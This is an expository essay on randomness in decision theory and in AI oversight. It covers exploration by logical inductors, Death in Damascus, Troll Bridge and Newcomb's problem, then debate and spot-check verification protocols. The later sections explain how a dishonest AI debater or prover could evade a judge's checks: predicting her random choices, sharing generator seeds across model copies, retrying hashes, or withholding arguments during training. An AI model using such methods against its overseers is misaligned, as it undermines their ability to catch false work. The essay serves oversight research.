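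Since the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it must actually earn 0.55 on average. To do so, it must bet on π when the alternative payment is 0.3 and take the payment when it is 0.6, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. If a hypothesis predicts 0.9 for the π bet, its record falls by about 0.4 per test, reaching about −40 after 100 tests.

A general theorem covers any option whose payoffs look random, meaning that no selection rule that runs within a certain time limit can pick out rounds in advance on which the average payoff differs from the expected one. If the agent runs within the same time limit, its long-run average reward will be at least the option's expected payoff.

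The time limit has to cover the agent because the agent's choice of when to test is itself a selection rule. An agent that could foresee the digits might test the 0.49 hypothesis only when the digit was 0. The hypothesis would then have a terrible record, giving the agent an excuse to turn down a sound bet. The tests are fair only if the agent can't predict the payoffs.

### An offer that depends on the agent's program

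The same theory covers a problem that Oesterheld and colleagues call the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which the environment predicts the agent's choice. The first option pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. No deterministic agent can know all logical facts and take the option it knows pays more, because it would know its own choice. If it were going to take the first option, it would know that the second pays 1 and prefer that, and if it were going to take the second, it would know that the second pays 0 and prefer the first.

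A boundedly rational agent learns to take the first option in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The hypothesis that recommends it and promises 1/2 always keeps its promise, while the second option pays 0 every time the agent tries it. (Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately do not require the agent to randomize.)

A private coin would improve the result. Suppose the environment runs its own copy of the agent's program with separate random bits, and the agent takes the second option with probability q. That option then pays 1 with probability 1 − q, so the agent's expected reward is

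(1 − q)/2 + q(1 − q).

The expected reward is highest at q = 1/4, where it is 0.5625. If the program instead contains the seed of its own generator, the copy makes the same choice as the agent every time. The second option then gives no reward whenever the agent takes it, and the expected reward at q = 1/4 falls to 0.375. Randomizing with a seed that the copy shares is therefore worse than not randomizing, however good the generator is.

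### Death in Damascus

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives a version of a dilemma that Allan Gibbard and William Harper popularized in 1978. A woman in Damascus learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, but Death has predicted which city she will choose and will be waiting there. She values survival at $1,000,000.

She can't settle on either city if she reasons about what her choice would cause. Once she expects to stay in Damascus, she would rather be in Aleppo, and once she expects to flee, she would rather stay. *Death in Damascus*, a LessWrong article, describes this as an infinite loop and gives the standard remedy of allowing mixed strategies, such as tossing a coin.

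The coin helps only if Death can't foresee how it will land. Let r be the probability that Death predicts the toss correctly. She survives with probability 1 − r and pays for the journey half the time, so her expected payoff is

$1,000,000 × (1 − r) − $500.

If Death can only guess, r is 1/2 and the payoff is $499,500. If Death has the seed of the generator that she uses as a coin, r is 1, so she still dies and loses an average of $500 that she would have kept by staying in Damascus. The coin is better than certain death as long as Death predicts it less than 99.95 percent of the time. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) also recommends the coin, provided it is a truly random source that "even Death cannot predict".

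As with the audit, it is safest to draw after the other side has committed, so she does best to toss a physical coin once Death has chosen a city.

Philosophers disagree about whether she should pay for the coin. Arif Ahmed argued in 2014 that causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would cause, wrongly advises against paying even a small fee. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sets out the case in *Dicing with death*. An agent who declines the coin almost always dies, because Death has predicted what she will do without it. But if she is undecided and thinks Death equally likely to be in either city, then by her own estimate staying would give her the same even chance of survival as the coin, without the fee. In a separate discussion, Schwarz notes that the decision to toss has the advantage of not undermining itself, because it gives her no new reason to prefer either city.

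A mental calculation can also stand in for a coin toss. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, suggests adding up the digits of one's phone number and choosing by whether the sum is even. Few people know the answer before they work it out, so the result seems random to them, but a predictor that simulates their thoughts would get the same sum. Neal thinks such a predictor might even have to simulate coin tosses, because it would also have to model the person's surroundings.

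### Why a learning agent tries actions it expects to be bad

In Death in Damascus, the agent needs a coin because it faces an adversary. Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why an agent that learns from its own predictions may need one even without an adversary.

Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and uses a logical inductor to estimate how much it would get from each. One trader in the inductor's market has most of the money and makes a conditional bet that the agent would get nothing if it took the $10. The bet is void if the agent takes the $5. The agent relies on the market's price and takes the $5, so the trader loses nothing. The trader can do the same in every later round, so the agent never learns that it could have had $10.

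Exploration breaks this pattern by making the agent take each action with some small probability ε, regardless of the payoff it expects. Whenever the agent takes the $10, the trader loses money, and eventually the trader can no longer distort the price. The agent then takes the $10 in all but a small share of rounds.

The exploration has to be unpredictable to the traders, or they could place their false bets only in rounds without exploration. A logical inductor can supply suitable pseudorandom choices. For example, an agent can go left whenever the inductor gives "this agent goes left" a probability below 1/2, and right otherwise. If that probability stayed below 1/2, the agent would always go left and traders could profit by betting on left, and if it stayed above 1/2, they could profit by betting on right. Their trading therefore pushes the probability towards 1/2, and no efficient trader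 can reliably profit from predicting the choices, although the agent uses no random source. The agent may still go left many times in a row, and anyone who can run the same inductor can reproduce every choice exactly.

Rare exploration makes the estimates less accurate. An agent can estimate the reward from an action by dividing

E[reward, counted only when it takes the action] / P[it takes the action].

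*Musings on Exploration* (2018) points out that a small error in the underlying estimates grows as the probability of the condition shrinks, because the agent divides by that probability. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the numerator is off by 0.001. If the agent takes the action 10 percent of the time, the estimate is off by 0.01. At 1 percent it is off by 0.1, and at 0.1 percent it is off by 1, the entire range of possible rewards.

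Collecting data also takes longer when the agent explores less often. If rewards are 0 or 1 with equal chance, estimating their mean with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,500 trials. An agent that tries the action once in a hundred rounds needs about 250,000 rounds, and one that tries it once in a million rounds needs 2.5 billion.

The agent can explore less as it learns. If it explores with probability 1/n in round n, it explores about 14 times on average in the first million rounds, and the expected number grows without limit. But a trader can limit its false bets to rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the agent explores in those rounds only once on average over all time. To prevent this, the agent needs to set aside some exploration for every infinite set of rounds that an efficient trader could pick out. It can reserve a smaller share for each additional set, so that the total rate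 of exploration still falls to zero.

### Pseudorandom choices and the agent's own predictor

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, approached the same difficulty using what she calls optimal predictors, which are efficient estimators that no other efficient procedure can noticeably improve on. Two such predictors must nearly agree about what happens, but they may disagree about actions that the agent never takes. *Logical counterfactuals using optimal predictor schemes* gives a condition under which they agree about those actions too. Roughly, the predictor must not predict the agent's action with too much certainty.

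In 2016 she showed how an agent can meet this condition by making its choices pseudorandom. Suppose it wants to take three actions with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. For each decision problem x, a fixed function h supplies numbers between 0 and 1. The agent takes the first action if the first number is at most 0.2. Otherwise, it takes the second action if the second number is at most 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and the third action if not. With truly random numbers, this procedure gives the intended probabilities.

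The function h is deterministic, so Kosoy has to define what makes it random enough. Let an efficient procedure S select some of the decision problems, with S(x) = 1 for those it selects and 0 for the rest. Let f be any bounded function that doesn't change too abruptly. For every such S and f, the average of

S(x) · (f(h(x)) − E[f])

over the decision problems must be close to zero, where E[f] is the average that truly random numbers would give. No efficient procedure can then pick out problems on which the numbers are unusually high, low or otherwise lopsided. As in logical induction, the test is whether anyone can find an exceptional subset. The procedures in question are as powerful as the agent's own predictor, and a stronger outside predictor might still foresee every choice.

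If the numbers pass this test and the agent gives each of n actions a probability of at least ζ, the predictor can't dismiss any action. The theorem concerns the lowest eigenvalue of a matrix of predictions, which is roughly the smallest probability that the predictor gives to any action. Apart from a small average error, this is at least

ζ^n / (n(n + 1)).

The bound is usable when an agent has only a few actions, but it shrinks quickly as the number of actions grows. With ζ = 0.1, it is about 1 in 600 for two actions and 1 in 12,000 for three. If the choices were truly random, an accurate predictor would give every action a probability of at least 1 in 10.

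Kosoy also proves that suitable functions exist, by showing that a function chosen at random almost certainly passes the test if the decision problems are varied enough. But the proof doesn't supply a function that the agent could run, because a random function generally has no short description. In practice the agent would need a function that it can compute but its predictor can't anticipate, such as a cryptographic generator with a seed that the predictor doesn't see.

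### Troll Bridge

In the cases so far, exploration reveals what an action would do, but the Troll Bridge problem is designed to prevent this. The AI researcher Abram Demski describes it in *Troll Bridge* and credits all the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge for a reward of 10 or stay where it is for 0. If it crosses for a bad reason, such as exploration, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent receives −10.

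An agent that avoids the bridge and crosses only to explore will see the bridge explode every time. The agent concludes that crossing is dangerous, although crossing by choice would be safe. A simple trial-and-error learner may avoid this mistake if it starts optimistic, since it then crosses by choice from the first round and usually succeeds.

An agent that reasons about its own program can talk itself out of crossing even after a long run of successes:

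1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10.
2. It can also prove that staying leads to 0, so it never chooses to cross. If it crosses anyway, it must be exploring, or its logic must be inconsistent.
3. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to −10, and stops crossing.

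This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the random numbers, because the troll responds to the agent's reason for crossing, but the troll does have to know that reason. Suppose the agent's random draws are secret, and the troll knows only what the agent would choose if it weren't exploring. If the agent would have stayed, the troll knows that any crossing is exploration and can punish it. If the agent would have crossed anyway, the troll can't tell whether it was exploring. Secrecy therefore protects an agent that already crosses by choice, but doesn't help one that has yet to learn that crossing is safe.

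*Musings on Exploration* argues that this is not a fair objection to exploration, since someone could design a similar troll for almost any method of trying out new actions. The troll attacks the agent's ability to run a controlled experiment, and no learner should be expected to do well without that ability. The essay suggests one possible exception, Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a theory of the world at random, weighted by its beliefs, and acts as if that theory were true. A commenter replied that this still involves randomizing, so a troll could target it too. The author then conceded that a variant might be vulnerable.

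Demski takes Troll Bridge seriously for a different reason. He thinks an agent is reasoning badly about its options if it becomes certain the bridge will explode only because it has proved that it would have to be malfunctioning to cross. He doesn't expect anyone to meet such a troll, and he admits that the problem may be too hard.

*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) describes a modified logical inductor that can learn to cross. Crossing by choice is worth 1, staying 0.5 and an explosion 0. In an ordinary logical inductor, a proof that crossing is bad lets traders bet enough on that conclusion to outweigh all the others. The modified version limits how many shares a trader can buy at a time. A wealthy trader can then keep the estimated value of crossing above 0.5, so the agent goes on crossing. Because most crossings succeed, the shares this trader buys for about 51 cents usually pay a dollar,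 and it should stay rich enough to continue. The argument assumes that news of explosions doesn't arrive disproportionately often, and it relies on an unproved conjecture about gamblers with unequal bankrolls. *Passing Troll Bridge* calls the construction "horribly hacky".

A stronger objection to exploring at random, made in *Musings on Exploration*, is that some actions can't be undone, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or flying downward when close to the ground. If an agent has a one in a million chance of trying such an action at each decision, it has about a 63 percent chance of trying it at least once in a million decisions. Using perfectly random numbers wouldn't reduce that chance. The essay recommends exploring only when the agent expects to gain more from the information than it loses by exploring, and asking a human first if the action might be a trap.

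### When being predictable pays

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers a person two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The person may want the predictor to foresee their choice.

A coin shows the difference from Death in Damascus. Scott Aaronson has suggested a rule for people who randomize, which Neal describes. If the predictor foresees that someone will take one box with probability p, it fills the opaque box with probability p. The expected payoff is then

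$1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p).

The expected payoff is highest at p = 1, and a fair coin reduces it from $1,000,000 to $500,500. In the Damascus case, by contrast, a coin raised the chance of survival from about zero to one half. Robert Nozick, who introduced the problem with the two boxes in print in 1969, penalized randomizing more heavily by specifying that the opaque box is empty for anyone who does it.

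The first obstacle Garrabrant describes is that an agent can't observe the results of actions it doesn't take, and exploration can give it misleading evidence about them. He considers an agent that can take $5 or $10, and also receives a large bonus for being predicted to take the $5. The predictor is exactly as capable as the agent and can't foresee when the agent will explore. For example, the bonus could be $100 times the predicted probability that the agent takes the $5.

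An agent that takes the $5 in 99 percent of rounds gets a bonus of $99, for a total of $104. When it explores and takes the $10, the bonus is the same and the total is $109. The agent learns that the $10 is better by $5 and switches. The predictor then learns of the switch, and the bonus drops to $1. Now the agent gets $11 in most rounds, and $6 when it explores by taking the $5. Its usual total has fallen by $93, but each time it explores, it again finds that taking the $10 earns $5 more.

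If the predictor can foresee the exploration, the agent soon learns to take the $5 instead. When it explores the $5, the predictor expects this and pays the full bonus, for a total of $105. When it takes the $10, it gets only $10. The agent and its pseudorandom choices are the same in both cases, and only the predictor's computing power differs. Whether noise is random enough therefore depends on how the agent and the predictor compare, and an agent may do better if its noise is *not* random enough. In Death in Damascus, however, a stronger predictor hurts the agent by making the same coin useless.

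The theory of Oesterheld and colleagues fits this pattern. Their agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem because a hypothesis that recommends doing so and promises a high reward keeps passing its tests. The theorem behind this result requires that taking one box is guaranteed to yield a high reward every time, so the predictor must foresee the tests as well as the agent's ordinary choices.

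People disagree about whether taking one box is the right choice. Neal argues for taking both if the predictor relies on statistics about similar people, since nothing the person now thinks can change the contents. If the predictor simulates the person's thoughts, he favours one box, because the person can't tell whether they are the simulation whose choice determines what is in the box. He also shows that if the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, the best choice may be to randomize. His argument for two boxes assumes that each person plays only once. Garrabrant's agent plays repeatedly, and its past choices affect later predictions, so its losses are real whichever choice is right in a single game.

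In Garrabrant's second obstacle, the agent has information that the predictor lacks. The agent sees a random bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, before choosing between $5 and $10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large bonus, say $100, provided the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0.

An agent that takes the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1 earns $57.50 on average. But an agent that learns from each round separately takes the $10 both times and averages only $10. When the bit is 0, no bonus is available, so the $10 is the better choice. When the bit is 1, its choice can't affect what it would have done with a 0, so it takes the $10 again. Garrabrant compares the problem to poker, and to refusing to answer a question even when one has nothing to hide, so that a refusal never gives a secret away.

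A Bayesian agent can solve the problem by choosing its policy as if it had not yet seen the bit, a method known as updateless decision theory. If the bit comes from a coin toss, the agent can easily return to the probabilities it had before it looked. If the bit is a digit of π that the agent has computed, it would have to return to a state in which it didn't yet know that mathematical fact, and logical inductors have no fixed starting probabilities that would allow this. A pseudorandom bit can therefore be harder for the agent to handle than a random one, even if both are equally hard for the predictor to predict.

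### Exploring over policies

In *Predictable Exploration* (2017), Demski traces the agent's failure in Newcomb's problem to how it explores. By exploring unpredictably, the agent learns what happens when its action is a surprise, but it needs to know what would happen if everyone expected that action. The obvious remedy is to explore using a pseudorandom source simple enough for others to predict.

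Demski sees two problems with this. First, if the agent's own inductor can also predict the exploration, the agent knows which action it will take each time, and its estimates for the other actions are again unreliable. Second, other players can exploit predictable actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that predictably cooperates gives the other player a reason to defect, so it learns to defect itself. Predictable exploration of single actions also wouldn't teach an agent when to randomize, as it should in Damascus.

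For the second problem, Demski proposes exploring policies instead of actions. A policy can be a rule for responding to what the other player is likely to do. His example, NicerBot, estimates the probability that the other player will cooperate, then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. Two NicerBots that predict each other accurately raise each other's probability of cooperating until both always cooperate. Any other player that predicts it will face a NicerBot also has a reason to cooperate, because each increase in its own probability of cooperating raises NicerBot's by the same amount. An agent that occasionally and predictably becomes a NicerBot could learn that the policy works well and adopt it even when it isn't exploring.

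Demski admits that this may fail against real opponents. The standard logical-inductor agents defect against NicerBot. A very sophisticated player may defect too, hoping to teach the agent an even more generous policy. Such a player can use the agent's exploration to train it by rewarding some policies and punishing others.

He addresses the first problem by splitting the decision into two stages. The agent first runs its inductor for a short time and uses the result to choose a policy, with some exploration. It then runs the inductor for longer and lets the policy determine the action. The scheme deliberately uses exploration that the agent can't predict at the first stage but others who compute for longer can. The agent's estimates therefore stay sound, and the others respond to the policy as something they expected.

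The short run has to be long enough to choose a sensible policy and short enough for others to predict, and Demski doesn't know how to find the right length in general. The space of policies is also far too large for an early, crude inductor to search, so someone has to find a small set of policies that is still useful. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (2018), a later attempt to make predictable exploration precise, opens with a warning that it has major flaws.

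A commenter on Demski's proposal observed that an agent can predictably choose a policy whose actions are hard to predict. The woman in Damascus can let Death know that she will toss a coin, as long as he can't foresee how it lands. In Newcomb's problem, the same agent can let the predictor know that it will take one box. The agent would still have to learn which policy suits which predictor, which requires reliable estimates of how others would respond to policies it rarely adopts.

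## Debates and proofs in which the judge checks random steps

A judge can use randomness to check the reasoning of an AI system far more capable than she is. Suppose the system writes an argument of 100,000 steps, and she can check any single step but has no time to check them all. If 5 percent of the steps are false and she checks 60 at random, her chance of catching at least one false step is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. The chance would be the same for a billion steps if 5 percent were false. If the system can identify in advance which 60 steps she will check, it can make those true and put its falsehoods elsewhere.

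Random checks are unlikely to catch a single error. If only one of the 100,000 steps is false, 60 checks find it with probability 0.06 percent, yet one false step can be enough to reach a false conclusion. For problems with an exact mathematical definition, the PCP theorem from complexity theory offers a remedy. It gives a way to encode a solution so that reading just three randomly chosen bits has a real chance of exposing a false one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites the theorem as an inspiration.

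### What a verifier gains from random coins

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computation exchanges messages with a polynomial-time verifier and tries to convince it that a statement is true. The proof is sound if the verifier accepts a false statement only with small probability, whatever the prover does.

*Fiat-Shamir in the Plain Model from Derandomization* (Chen, Rothblum and Tell, 2024) points out that if the verifier tosses no coins, the prover can work out all the verifier's questions in advance and send the whole conversation as one message. The verifier then only checks a written proof. Interactive proofs with a deterministic verifier therefore cover just the problems in NP, those whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Adi Shamir proved around 1990 that interactive proofs with a randomized verifier cover all of PSPACE, the problems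 that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

Many of these proofs are built on the sumcheck protocol, which illustrates how the verifier uses randomness. The prover claims that a polynomial in n variables adds up to S over all 2^n ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. It sends a one-variable polynomial g(x), which should equal the sum over all the other variables when the first is set to x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = S, picks a random number r from a finite field, and asks the prover to show in the same way that the sum with the first variable set to r is g(r). After n rounds every variable has a value, and the verifier evaluates the original polynomial once to check the last claim.

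If S is wrong, the prover has to send a wrong g to pass the check. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d values, so the wrong g gives the correct value at r with probability at most d/p, where p is the size of the field. With 100 variables, degree 3 and a field of about 2^61 numbers, a false claim passes all the rounds with probability at most about 1.3 × 10^−16.

A prover that can predict r in just one round can almost always cheat. It adds c(x − r) to the correct polynomial, choosing c so that g(0) + g(1) equals the false total, which is possible unless r is 1/2. The added term is zero at x = r, so the claim that goes into the next round is true, and the prover can answer honestly from then on.

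A proof verifier may need randomness even if efficient randomized algorithms can be derandomized. P = BPP would let the verifier do without coins in any calculation it carries out alone, because nobody adapts the input to the coins. In an interactive proof, however, the prover chooses its messages, and the coins are useful because the prover cannot predict them. Chen and Tell (2022), in *When Arthur has Neither Random Coins nor Time to Spare*, note that removing randomness from all interactive proofs would make NP equal to PSPACE.

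Proofs with a fixed number of rounds are easier to derandomize. Suppose the verifier sends one random string and the prover replies. Under suitable hardness assumptions, a generator with a very short seed can replace the random string, and the prover can send a reply for every seed. The verifier accepts if most of the replies pass its check. Knowing all the strings in advance doesn't help the prover, because if the statement is false, most of the strings have no reply that would pass. With more rounds, the prover has to reply to every possible sequence of questions. For c messages and a verifier that runs in time T, Chen and Tell's method takes roughly n·T^(c/2) time. This is polynomial if c is fixed, but not if c grows with the size of the problem, as it does in the sumcheck protocol.

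### Two debaters and a judge without coins

The PSPACE result and the PCP theorem use the exact definition of the computation being checked. Human judgement has no such definition, so a verifier can only ask a person questions. Complexity theorists model this as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that both results become false when computations may consult an arbitrary oracle.

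Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, avoids the difficulty by using two competing AI systems. In a simple version, debater A writes out an entire computation, including the answers it expects a person to give. Debater B names one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. B has no real error to name if every step is right, but if A's conclusion is false, at least one step is wrong, and an honest B wins if it can find that step.

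This judge uses no randomness. A gains nothing from knowing exactly how she will behave, because B picks the step she checks after A has committed to all the steps. Debate can therefore find the single false step that 60 random checks would almost certainly miss.

Debate also requires the judge to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of the input and the debate that a judge has to inspect. If a circuit of s logic gates computes the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. Debater A writes down the value of every gate, and the judge reads the number of the gate that debater B disputes, then the values of that gate and its two inputs. For a million gates, this is about 23 bits. In general, for inputs of n bits, a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n can decide every problem in PSPACE.

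Randomness would barely reduce the number of bits the judge has to read. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, a deterministic judge has to read at least log₂ n bits, and a randomized judge who may err a third of the time has to read at least log₂ n − 3. For a million-bit input, these minimums are about 20 and 17 bits. But the results assume debaters with unlimited computation, so they don't show whether a real debater B, with limited computation, could find the false step.

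### A debate about uncertain human judgement

People don't always give the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat human judgement as a stochastic oracle, which answers "yes" to each question with some fixed probability, independently each time.

In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and A has to leave out studies with clear flaws. Suppose 75 percent of people would call a certain study flawed. If A could simply write down one possible answer, it could always choose the one that suits its conclusion and defend it as something that a person might say. The protocol prevents this by making A state probabilities and leaving the outcomes to chance. At each step:

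1. A states the probability p that the next bit of the computation is 1, given the earlier bits that matter for it.
2. Each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1, which should be uniformly random. Their sum, without its whole-number part, is z.
3. The bit is 1 if z ≤ p, and 0 otherwise.
4. B may stop the debate and dispute p. The judge then puts the question to many people. She rejects A's claim if their share of "yes" answers differs from p by 1/(4d) or more, and accepts it otherwise.

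If B never stops the debate, the judge accepts A's claim when the last bit is 1.

The number d controls how precise A has to be. Small errors in the stated probabilities can add up over a long computation, so the protocol needs a limit on their combined effect. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing the oracle's probabilities by at most η changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than Kη. If a computation picks one of 1,000 questions at random and returns the answer, K is about 1. If it returns "yes" only when all 1,000 answers are "yes", K can be in the hundreds. When each answer is "yes" with probability 0.999, the probability of a final "yes" is 0.37, and lowering each answer's probability to 0.998 reduces it to 0.14.

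The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and the judge needs a number of human answers proportional to K². The protocol therefore saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. The number of answers does not grow with the length of the computation, but even for K = 1, the formula gives about 20 million answers to settle one dispute. A version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean has different constants.

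The theorem applies when the full computation outputs "yes" with probability above 2/3 if the right answer is "yes", and below 1/3 if it is "no". An honest A then wins a true claim with probability at least 3/5 (completeness), whatever B does. If B is honest, A wins a false claim with probability at most 2/5 (soundness), whatever A does. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even if its opponent has unlimited computation. If the judge repeats the debate 131 times with fresh random numbers and goes with the majority, she errs at most about 1 percent of the time.

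### Who must not predict which number

Each honest debater protects itself with its own random number. If A's number is uniform and B picks a number without seeing A's, z is uniform whatever B picks. If B sees A's number first, B can choose z and therefore the bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues obtain the numbers from separate copies of the debaters that cannot communicate. This precaution fails if both debaters use generators with the same seed, because each can then compute the other's number. This could easily happen when the debaters are copies of one model.

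The damage depends on how far ahead a dishonest A can foresee z. If it can foresee only the next value, it can state a slightly wrong p whenever this changes the bit, but the proof already allows for errors of that size. Foreseeing the whole sequence helps A much more. For example, an artificial computation might use the answers to 20,000 questions on which people are evenly split. It outputs "yes" only if the number of "yes" answers is odd in both the first 10,000 and the last 10,000. This happens a quarter of the time, so the right answer is "no".

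Here K = 2 is enough, and A can state any p between about 0.4992 and 0.5008 without an honest B objecting. In each half, about 17 values of z fall in that range, and A can choose the bit for each of them. If A knows all the values in advance, it needs only one such choice in each half to make both counts odd. It then wins with its false claim almost every time, although the theorem would limit it to 40% of the time.

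In the Lean version, an outside source supplies z, so that source has to be unpredictable to both debaters.

Neither A nor B may know in advance which people the judge will ask. A could otherwise fit p to their opinions, and B could object only where it knew their answers would favor it. Suppose a version of the protocol asked so few people that each check had a 1 in 50 chance of going against an honest A. If B could foresee the answers to all 200 steps of a debate, it would find at least one such step 98 percent of the time. The judge can prevent this by selecting the people after B has objected.

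With a cryptographic generator, the guarantee no longer covers debaters with unlimited computation, because they could recover the seed from earlier values. For debaters with bounded computation, the replacement argument works well, because for any fixed question the hypothetical distinguisher can be given the right answer as a single built-in bit. The distinguisher also has to simulate the people's answers, which is feasible if a modest computation can reproduce their probabilities.

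Debate also depends on the debaters arguing well, which better random numbers cannot ensure. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to train an AI research agent. The agent must not hold back good arguments during training to keep them from being reinforced. The protocol must stop a debater from winning with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can feasibly find. The human judgements must also be good enough to reward correct answers. Even then, the safety case only limits the share of wrong answers, so it suits work in which a few mistakes do little harm. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind.

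### Spot checks with a single prover

Debate also assumes that the two systems are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this unrealistic and ask what a judge can do with a single prover. No method works for every computation that consults an oracle, because if the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

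They therefore consider robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. To make a false result look right, the prover then has to falsify more than that fraction, and random checks are good at finding widespread errors. One of their protocols works as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the judge a short hash of the list, which commits it to every entry.
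2. It proves, with standard cryptographic tools, that it knows a list matching the hash for which the computation gives the claimed result.
3. The judge picks random positions in the list. The prover reveals those entries and shows that they match the hash.
4. The judge puts the revealed questions to the oracle, which may be a human expert, and compares the answers.

With ε = 5 percent, 60 checks again expose a false list about 95 percent of the time, and 541 checks reduce the chance of missing it to about 2^−40. As with the audit, the positions have to be unpredictable only until the prover commits by sending the hash.

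The main results differ in what they assume about the prover and the oracle:

| Setting | Can questions depend on earlier answers? | Soundness | Oracle answers the judge checks | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust computation | No | Statistical | σ/ε | D |
| ε-robust computation | Yes | Statistical | σd/ε | dD |
| ε-robust computation | Yes | Computational | 1/ε | Constant |
| Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Yes | Computational | 1 | Nearly constant |

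The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. In the statistical rows, the judge accepts a false claim with probability at most 2^−σ. D is the depth of the computation, and d is the number of levels of questions, where each level may depend on answers from earlier levels.

Statistical soundness holds against a prover with unlimited computation, while computational soundness holds only against provers that run in polynomial time. The protocol above is only computationally sound because a prover with unlimited computation could find two lists with the same hash, wait for the judge's positions, and reveal entries from whichever list would pass. The statistically sound protocols don't use the hash, but they need more rounds and more work from the judge's computer. If questions can depend on earlier answers, the prover sends checksums from error-correcting codes instead.

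If the judge takes her random bits from a pseudorandom generator, the protocol loses statistical soundness, which is soundness against provers with unlimited computation. In the sumcheck example, such a prover can normally identify a 128-bit seed from three challenges of about 61 bits each. It can then predict the fourth challenge, and one correct prediction is enough to cheat. With a cryptographic generator and a secret seed, the protocol keeps only computational soundness, which holds against provers with limited computation.

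The last row of the table covers an oracle with much more structure, such as a large database extended to a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers. The judge can check them against the oracle at a single random point, because two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point. Human judgement is unlikely to have this structure.

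It is reasonable to hope that results will be robust, meaning that a few different human answers would not change them. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes anyway, so a result without this property means little. They suggest rephrasing questions or taking the majority view of several people. That helps with careless errors, but some tasks do depend on one detail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention contracts and laws in which a misplaced comma cost millions of dollars. If one clause in a thousand is harmful, 60 random checks find it about 6 percent of the time. A debater who can recognise the clause would point it out to the judge, so the choice between random checks and debate depends partly on whether the judge is more worried about isolated errors or about having no honest opponent for the AI.

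### Replacing the judge's coins with a hash

Interactive proofs require the verifier to be present to send challenges at the right moments. The Fiat–Shamir method removes this requirement. After each of its messages, the prover applies a public hash function to the conversation so far and uses the result as the verifier's next challenge. This produces a single document that anyone can check later by recomputing the hashes.

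The prover now computes its own challenges, and nothing about them is secret. They are still hard to exploit because each challenge depends on the message before it, so a prover that changes the message to suit the challenge also changes the challenge. The hash imitates drawing a random challenge after the prover has committed to its message.

If a hash function chooses which answers to check, the prover can retry in private. When 5 percent of the answers are false and 60 are checked, a list passes 4.6 percent of the time, so the prover needs about 22 attempts on average to find a version whose hash selects only true answers. Raising that to about 2^128 attempts requires checking about 1,730 answers. A live judge avoids this problem by drawing the positions herself after the prover has committed to the list.

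Arnon and Yogev (2025) explain in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* that cryptographers can prove the method sound if they treat the hash as a truly random function that everyone can consult. In practice, programmers use an ordinary hash function such as SHA-256 and assume that the guarantee still holds. Nearly all systems that produce short proofs of large computations, including some that secure blockchains, depend on this assumption.

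Researchers had long known of artificial protocols for which the assumption fails. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed that it also fails for a widely studied proof system used in practice. For any hash function the system uses, the paper shows how to construct a computation and a proof of a false statement about it that the verifier accepts. It also shows how to take any program and any chosen output, and write an equivalent program for which the verifier accepts a proof of that output. The system's security therefore depends on how a program is written as well as on what it computes.

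The attack works because the computation can evaluate the hash function, so the statement can depend on the challenge meant to test it. The interactive version is safe from this attack because no program can compute the results of coin tosses the verifier hasn't made yet. The attack is especially relevant if an AI writes both a program and the proof about it, because the attacker needs to control both.

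Arnon and Yogev consider it impractical to prevent the attack by allowing only computations too simple to evaluate the hash, because good hash functions are quick to compute and proof systems exist to handle large computations. They propose that the prover first solve a puzzle derived from its message and then include the solution in the hash. Solving the puzzle takes more work than the computation can perform, but the verifier can check the solution quickly. They prove that, in an idealized model, this blocks the known kind of attack on three-message protocols, and they leave longer protocols to future work.

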